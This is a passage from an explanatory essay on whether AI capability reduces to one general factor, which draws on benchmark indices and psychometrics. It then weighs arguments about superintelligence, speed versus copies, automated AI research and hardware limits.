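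The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. Within a family, each tenfold increase in the computation used for training raised the first component by about the same amount. Training computation is therefore a plausible cause of the factor, at least within a family. Ruan and colleagues also used weak models to estimate how scores on simple benchmarks relate to performance on tasks with many steps, and this relationship let them accurately predict how the much stronger GPT-4 would do on those tasks.

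Those models are now old. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The share may have fallen partly because newer benchmarks include tasks such as operating a computer, which require different skills from answering questions.

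The results also depend on the choice of tests. In an earlier analysis, Ilić found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation on two leaderboards, while Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to account for 82% on another set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to narrow sets of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and the right set for AI may be different.

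The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a published number. It now combines 41 benchmarks. Its formula, which comes from educational testing, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a C of 130 and GPT-5 has a C of 150. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with a C of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with a C of 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, which lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

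Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested an early version of the index on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They then tried to predict the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark.

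The case for a single quantity is strong. One number per model reproduces most scores on dozens of tests, predicts results on a test outside the set better than most individual tests do, and rises with the amount of computation used in training. If two models are far apart on this number, the higher one will very probably do better on almost any new benchmark. Ho and colleagues nevertheless call the single number a simplification, which they adopted to find out how much it could explain.

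*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the index's intervals, like those of IQ, depend on modelling assumptions. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as going from 85 to 100. This is an objection to statements such as "twice as capable", but not to ranking systems on a single scale, which requires only their order.

### The second factor

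In Epoch's analysis, the second component was borderline significant, and the later ones were no larger than random data would produce. The second component's weights were positive for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as using a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative for some vision tests and the hardest maths. A colleague of the Epoch researcher recognised this pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, which had the five highest scores on the component, while GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

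Ho and colleagues found something similar in the scores that their formula predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a software benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The difference persisted into 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On Epoch's separate subject indices, Astra scored a record 170 in maths, but it trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167.

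### The general factor in people

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and to be better at telling musical notes apart. To explain this, he proposed a general factor, which he called *g*. It typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores on a broad set of mental tests, roughly the share that Epoch found for AI models.

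Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats AI models as if they were people taking a battery of tests. He points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. The general factor therefore describes differences within a population. One model's ability to do many things is not evidence of a general factor, and if every model had identical scores, there would be no factor to find.

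In 2008, the psychologists Sheppard and Vernon reviewed fifty years of research and found a modest correlation between people's mental speed and their intelligence test scores. A correlation of 0.25, for example, would leave 94% of the variation in test scores unexplained.

Psychologists can often ignore differences in speed because people all think with the same kind of brain, and one healthy adult's reaction time is rarely more than a few times another's. Intelligence tests also usually compare people under the same time limit. AI systems can differ in speed by a factor of ten or more, so a score that leaves out speed loses much more information about them than about people.

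### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities, and a coin toss decides whether a person has each one. Each test draws on 50 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is how many of those 50 they have.

Any two tests share about 25 abilities, because half of the 50 that one test uses will on average be among the 50 that the other uses. The correlation between the two tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses, or 25/50 = 0.5. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for

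(1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55%

of the variation. That is about what Epoch found for AI models, yet the only thing behind it is a hundred coin tosses. A high score on the factor means that a person has many of the hundred abilities.

Benchmarks plausibly overlap in the skills they require. A maths test and a coding test both require a model to understand written instructions, keep track of several conditions and do arithmetic.

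In 2006 a group led by the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. For example, people who read well learn more words, which helps them read better. In a simplified version with two skills, each skill stops growing when it equals a personal limit plus half the other skill. The table shows four people, one for each combination of low (4) and high (10) limits on the two skills.

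| Limits for skills 1 and 2 | Level reached in skill 1 | Level reached in skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 and 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 and 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 8 |

In the second row, for instance, skill 1 is 10 + 12/2 = 16 and skill 2 is 4 + 16/2 = 12. The limits are uncorrelated, but the levels have a correlation of 0.8.

All three explanations produce the same kind of correlations, so it's hard to tell from a table of scores which is right. The explanations differ in what happens when someone improves one skill. If a single ability lies behind every score, improving one score means improving them all, unless the gain comes from training for the test itself. In Thomson's model, training helps only on tests that share the trained abilities. In the mutualism example, raising the first limit from 4 to 10 while the second stays at 4 raises skill 1 from 8 to 16 and skill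 2 from 8 to 12.

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch drew a similar distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, a developer can only raise one underlying ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement separately. There is some evidence for each. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs on many language tasks, as we would expect in a deep world. Claude is strong at coding without being as strong at advanced maths, which fits a contingent world, though Epoch considers this evidence weak. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also fits a contingent world.

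A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still rose with general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what developers trained a model on, so it's hard for them to be sure that no developer has trained for a given skill.

The cause of the correlation hardly matters when choosing between existing models, but it is very important for predicting the next one, because only the deep and mutualist explanations imply that improving one skill will improve others.

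### Newer models and missing columns

Part of the correlation comes from comparing models of different ages. Suppose A, B and C in the invented table came out in 2024, and D and E in 2026. Among A, B and C alone, the correlation between any two tests is −0.5, and the models' averages account for none of the variation. The whole general factor in the table comes from the gap between the two generations.

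Psychologists compare people of the same age because, in a study of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. Epoch warns that its correlations between AI benchmarks have a similar weakness. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings might differ more between benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases.

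The general factor is still real, because later models are better at almost everything. But a buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The ten models were therefore separated by at most about four months of progress, which is small enough for a model's particular strengths to matter more.

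The analysis also can't find a dimension that the tests don't measure. Most benchmarks record whether an answer is right, not how long it took or what it cost. Epoch's analysis combines each model's results at different reasoning settings and keeps the highest score. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's best performance, but it removes differences in time and cost before the calculation starts.

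We can add a speed test to the invented table as a fourth column, with scores on questions that allow only two seconds. The older models A, B and C are small and fast and score 80, while D scores 40 and E scores 20 because they often answer too late. These scores have a correlation of about −0.9 with each of the other three columns. The first component now accounts for even more of the variation, 85%, but its weight on the fourth test has the opposite sign, so a high score on this component means that a model gives good answers slowly.

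A factor that explains a large share of the variation is a scale from worse to better only if every test also counts in the same direction, as the benchmarks do in Epoch's analysis. If testers added columns for speed and cost, the directions might differ, since models that reason at length are often both more accurate and slower. Where a newer model is both better and faster, the directions would stay the same. Tables without these columns can't show how often each case occurs.

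### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

In November 2026 Epoch tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index.

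A score of 65% means that the work satisfied 65% of the items on a marking scheme, not that the model could do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains this grading in its account of an earlier round in October, and says that Epoch could hand a task over only if the score were 100%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who did that would have to redo the work, however many other items were right.

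Hong and colleagues give three reasons benchmarks can overstate what models can do at work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and developers sometimes train for the test. The October models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that required judgement. A general factor calculated from easily graded tests mostly reflects performance on that kind of task.

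The 17-point gap is uncertain because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation with its own house style, and a set that small can easily favour one model. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which made the remaining set harder for models. Even so, two models with nearly the same index differed a great deal on work that an employer wanted done.

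### Reporting a profile

Testers can report several scores for each model instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives each model 18, one for each ability. The method rates how much of each ability a question requires, then plots how the model's success rate changes as that requirement rises. Each score is estimated from one of these curves. The resulting ability profile is meant to explain why a model fails and predict whether it will succeed on a particular new question, which an overall average does poorly.

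Unlike Epoch AI's index, a profile of this kind doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of all the models, and notes that a model's index can therefore shift slightly when new results arrive for other models. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

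Profiles often leave two models unranked because each leads on some abilities. If a coin toss decided which of two models was better at each of the 18 abilities, one model would lead on all of them only about once in 131,000 comparisons. Real abilities rise together, so this happens much more often, especially when one model is a few years newer. The general factor therefore helps to show how often a partial order will rank two models.

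Even a detailed ability profile can leave out time and cost limits. The standard and Ultrafast versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should have the same 18 numbers in their profiles, although they run at very different speeds.

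## Does the lack of a single scale limit how far AI can surpass people?

If many pairs of systems cannot be ranked, it may seem meaningless to ask how far AI could surpass people. Davis raised a version of this objection against Bostrom's account of growth. Bostrom treats a system's intelligence as a quantity whose growth rate is the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of this work itself, the effort rises with its intelligence, so if the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. This argument works only if the quantity that grows is also the one that produces further growth.

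Davis objected that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals, and that brain size does not seem to explain much of the difference between people. He also argued that more intelligence need not bring more power. Brains grew far more before humans appeared than during human evolution, without a comparable gain in power. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no control over it, and the same might therefore be true of a supercomputer and a person.

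Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website, The Technium. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody can, because each is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

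Kelly added two arguments about limits. First, engineers can't make a machine that is best at everything, so a mind that does everything will be worse than specialists at their own tasks. Second, no physical quantity we know of is infinite, so intelligence must have a maximum, which may be close to the human level. He also made a version of the argument from limited time and memory. In theory any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, but only if we ignore those limits, so he argued that in practice a mind made of silicon will think differently from one made of living tissue.

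### Better at everything without a scale

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and there may be no correct way to combine them into one number. Yet every professional centre fielder is far better at the position than the reply's author, because they are better at every one of them.

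We could rank an AI system above a person without a single scale if the system did at least as well on every task at every time limit, and better on some. We wouldn't need to decide how much chess counts against cookery, or one second against one hour. The lack of a single scale means that some pairs can't be ranked, but it doesn't follow that an AI system and a person are such a pair.

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the web page for *If Anyone Builds It* that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans far outdo chimpanzees. They accept that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, and that more intelligence won't always bring more power. But they see no reason for these obstacles to appear right at the human level, since brains have limits that computers don't share.

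Other animals are better than humans at some things, as Kelly's squirrel example shows. But people can build substitutes for abilities they lack, such as a map for finding several thousand acorns, and a squirrel can't. So an AI system wouldn't need to be better than people at everything to far surpass them, only much better at the skills that decide most outcomes. Judging this requires weighting skills, but when the gap is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, nearly any sensible weighting gives the same result.

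Kelly's point about trade-offs is correct for systems with equal resources. Suppose a person has 20 units of computing resources to divide between two skills and puts 10 into each. A machine with 100 units can put 50 into each and beat the person at both, although, as Kelly predicts, it would lose at either skill to a machine that put all 100 units into that one.

Chess programs passed the best human players and then kept improving, which counts against his suggestion that the limit may be near us, though he could still be right. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists Bostrom's reasons for expecting the limit to be much higher. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can send signals about two million times faster. A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and its owner can copy or edit its software. These advantages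 in parts don't prove that the whole will be better, but engineers can avoid restrictions that evolution worked under.

Whether AI will dominate people is an empirical question. The models' failures on Epoch AI's workplace tasks and in Aggarwal and Welleck's live games show that it doesn't at the end of 2026. CITP expected a long period like this, in which machines overtake people in one skill after another, with no single date marking the change.

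### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it becomes more capable as minds are added or better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't.

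Each kind changes the performance profile differently. Greater speed shortens the time needed to reach any given level of performance, so an answer that takes a person ten hours takes the faster system one. Greater numbers raise performance only on tasks that divide into parts. Higher quality improves the best answer the system can give, however long it works. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, gives Bostrom's definition as a system at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. This excludes systems slower than people, such as a machine that produces brilliant proofs but needs a century for each.

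Speed and collective superintelligence correspond to the split between fast and cheap computation. Speed superintelligence needs low latency, which means high voltages, small batches and short distances between chips. Collective superintelligence needs throughput, so it can use slow chips, large batches and distant data centres. Quality superintelligence can use either arrangement, but if the quality comes from a bigger network, each step takes longer on the same hardware.

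Bostrom argues that the three kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks they can do immediately, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. This is plausible when there is no deadline, but a collective that needs a year to invent a faster mind can't use that mind for a task due today.

A large organisation may be more intelligent than one person without reacting any faster. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop in the American chain Target, an employee may try to stop the thief, but the company as a whole reacts no faster than that employee. *Superintelligence 5* notes that any extra intelligence the company contributes went into its procedures months or years before. A group can prepare slowly for an emergency it foresees, just as an engineer can work out in advance the settings for balancing a stick.

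### Many slow copies or one fast copy

*Superintelligence 5* also suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, and usually better, because it doesn't have to divide the work or coordinate. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together are only a little quicker than one.

This is right if one fast mind needs as much hardware as ten slow ones, but with current chips it needs much more. In tests by SemiAnalysis, the chips that served one user at about 260 tokens a second could have served about 300 users at 25 tokens a second each. Their owner can therefore run about 300 copies of a model at normal speed, or one copy at ten times normal speed.

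Suppose a project needs 300 hours of work by a normal-speed copy. The fast copy always takes 30 hours. By Brent's formula, 300 normal-speed copies need at most 1 hour plus the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps.

| Longest chain in the project | 300 copies at normal speed | One copy at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | at most 2 hours | 30 hours |
| 10 hours | at most 11 hours | 30 hours |
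| 29 hours | at most 30 hours | 30 hours |
| 100 hours | at most 101 hours | 30 hours |

The slow copies finish first if the longest chain of dependent steps is less than about a tenth of the total work. That may be true of testing thousands of possible drugs on a computer, but not of a mathematical argument in which each idea depends on the last. With twice the chips, the owner could run the fast copy and the slow copies together. The fast copy would finish the 100-hour chain in 10 hours, and the 300 slow copies would do the other 200 hours of work in less than an hour if it could be divided freely.

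The table leaves out losses from coordination, which can be large in groups of people. PhilGoetz, a commenter on the reading-group guide, estimated from four lists of important advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor, so total output hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organised, since researchers can't read most of what others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One said that the first paper on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, reported fairly simple measurements, while later experiments required stacking several delicate layers with great precision. Both explanations fit the figures, so we can't tell from the history of science how much a million extra AI researchers would achieve.

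### Companies with slow and fast workers

The choice between speed and numbers matters most for predicting how quickly AI could improve itself. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland explored this by imagining three AI companies with the same total computation.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
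| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | The usual mixture | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. To them, one calendar year is like 50 years of work, and each chip seems 50 times slower. SlowCorp is a human company slowed down by the same factor, with fewer and weaker staff.

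Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much speed and talent is so harmful, gaining it should be similarly helpful. AutomatedCorp should then progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Extra people help less as a team grows, so AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, while SlowCorp has a fifth. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that five times the staff does 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times the work, and that 50 times the staff does 50^0.3, or about 3.2, times the work.

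Like MIRI's restatement of Bostrom's argument, this one doesn't depend on a single scale, but it doesn't show that gains in one skill would carry over to others.

The main objection is that experiments take time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the sceptic's case that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and that better planning can stretch the available chips only so far. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a fraction *s* of research time goes on waiting for experiments and everything else becomes 50 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

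1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/50).

When *s* is 20%, research goes only 4.6 times as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, *s* must be about 8%, and for twenty times, about 3%. This calculation leaves out the larger number and higher quality of researchers, and researchers who think quickly would probably choose smaller experiments and plan them more carefully. Forethought concludes there is a good chance a shortage of computation wouldn't slow the process until its late stages.

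A second difficulty is that SlowCorp is so unusual. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher and only a week to use them, which is less time than a normal large training run takes. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more and developed training runs that finished in a day. So some of the harm we imagine comes from the sudden change, and SlowCorp may be a poor guide to the benefit of speeding up. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the difficulty of dividing training runs among more chips, but that's hard to do when guessing intuitively.

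Greenblatt and Lifland answer a related objection, that companies have already found the best balance between staff and chips, so faster staff would add little. In the same way, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much would gain little. They reply that computation for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without reaching the point where more of it adds little. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. A human company would look to the aliens like AutomatedCorp, and we would think the aliens wrong if they predicted that our speed would bring little benefit. The comparison makes it harder to claim that the benefits of speed happen to stop at human speed, but it doesn't measure those benefits.

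Their figures also understate how many chips extra speed takes on today's hardware. They assume that a researcher at normal speed needs a fifth of an H100 and one at 50 times normal speed needs ten, so the number of chips rises only in proportion to speed, and they say they are ignoring the savings from running more slowly. In SemiAnalysis's tests, ten times the speed took about 300 times the chips per user. Part of the factor of 50 comes from working day and night, which triples the hours without faster chips, and part from better coordination. Even so, a company with limited chips might prefer millions of slower researchers, at least for work that can easily be split up. Those researchers would need different ideas from one another, since a thousand identical teams might make the same discovery a thousand times. Greenblatt and Lifland assume someone has solved this problem.

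### Can a brain-sized machine think faster than a brain?

Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a machine as capable as a top researcher can run much faster than the researcher. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a trade-off between speed and memory would make this expensive.

At each step, a neural network uses energy to move and apply the strengths of the connections between its units. The power it needs is roughly the number of connections times the energy per connection times the number of steps per second, so at fixed power, doubling the speed means halving the size. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells, run at up to about 1,000 steps a second on about 10 watts. The same network would need about 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. He thinks a large, slow memory is generally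 more useful than a small, fast one, partly because a learning machine has to store what it has experienced.

GPUs are also limited by memory. Cannell estimates that one GPU from 2021 has enough arithmetic power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. Someone who buys 1,000 GPUs to hold the network gets enough arithmetic power for 1,000 copies, and can run a thousand minds at human speed but not one mind a thousand times faster.

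The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and Cannell puts each at about 5 bits. Storing them would take about 62 trillion bytes, enough to fill the memory of 780 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so the network can take only about 41 steps a second. In that time, the arithmetic units could serve hundreds of copies of the network. Companies process many users' requests together because of this same imbalance between memory and arithmetic speed. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* points out that brains avoid the imbalance and need no batching across copies.

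But the owner could exceed 41 steps a second by spreading the same network over 7,800 chips. Each chip would have a tenth as much to read and could finish in 2.4 milliseconds, so the network could run nearly ten times as fast. Each further gain in speed would come at a higher price, and adding chips would stop helping once messages between them took too long.

Cannell's critics replied that AI companies don't have to limit a machine to the power a brain uses. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than most workers in rich countries earn, though chips cost much more than the power to run them. Cannell answered that the world generates less than 5 trillion watts of electricity, which would support at most 250 million such machines. That would limit the number of machines, but a smaller number could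 still be fast.

Others disputed the physics behind Cannell's claim that an ordinary wire must use about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) to carry one bit one millimetre, because the signal has to overcome noise that builds up in each tiny section of the wire. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a contest for the best technical criticism. According to one entry, a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing 0.9 watts as heat, or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's minimum. The organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, became much more sceptical and thought his model of wires was probably invalid, but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible. A thick cable doesn't fit on a chip, where wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The trade-off between speed and size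 is therefore a fact about current engineering, but it has not been proven to be a law of nature.

Commercial services also show that large models are not confined to human speed. In 2023, OpenAI served GPT-4, a model with more than a trillion parameters, at about human reading speed, according to SemiAnalysis. By 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, about 75 times reading speed, and GPUs were running newer models at several times their standard speed.

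But these models are probably much smaller than a brain. A trillion parameters is about 1% of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, though a parameter and a synapse may not be equivalent. Cannell's argument is about brain-sized networks. If a model far smaller than a brain can match the best researchers, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume, it can probably run much faster than those researchers. If matching them takes a brain-sized network, the first such systems will more likely be numerous and slow, unless engineers move memory closer to the arithmetic units, as Cerebras has done.

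### A pool of systems instead of one mind

So far the comparison has been between a person and a single AI system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he describes intelligence as a problem-solving resource that need not belong to any one entity. Today's AI is a collection of models that people copy, combine and update. A language model can pass work to a vision model or a vehicle controller, and developers can improve each model using data from all its copies.

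Kelly's example supports this way of counting. He observes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. Even so, factories replaced a great deal of manual work. In the same way, a pool of specialised AI systems could surpass people at nearly every mental task even if no single system did. The pool needs a way to choose the right system for each job, and choosing takes time. The delay matters little in a legal office but much more in a robot that is about to drop a cup.

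Drexler also separates learning from doing. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly and adults intelligent because of what they can do. In people the two always go together, but an AI company can train a model, test it and then sell a version that no longer learns. He concludes that even very advanced AI can remain a manageable pool of services and doesn't have to become a single agent with its own goals. He accepts that people could build powerful agents but thinks their extra value is small. His argument shows that capability doesn't require an agent, but it doesn't show whether companies will choose to build agents.

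Another proposal separates knowledge from reasoning. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of what someone already knows, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. We can define both for an AI system from its performance profile. Crystallised intelligence is the score it gets with very little computation, such as a single pass through its network. Fluid intelligence is how much that score rises when the system uses all the computation it can.

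An AI system can be far ahead in knowledge and behind in reasoning, or the reverse. For example, one model might reason no better than today's models but have read everything that civilisation will write in the next few hundred years, while another reasons better than any person but knows only what people knew in the year 600. The first would give better instant answers about medicine or engineering, and the second might do better on an unfamiliar puzzle given a day to think. Each could surpass every living person at something important, but neither would be better than the other at everything.

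Reasoning can also produce knowledge. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, had a network that suggested good moves at a glance and a search that examined them more carefully. The search found better moves than the network alone, and DeepMind used games played that way to train a stronger network. The program could then find in a single pass moves that had previously needed a long search. A system can therefore use slow, cheap computation to prepare fast answers for later, which improves its performance at short time limits as well as long ones. This works for situations that resemble those in training. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could test whether its new moves were good. Judging a new idea in medicine or law takes longer and sometimes requires an experiment on patients or a court ruling.
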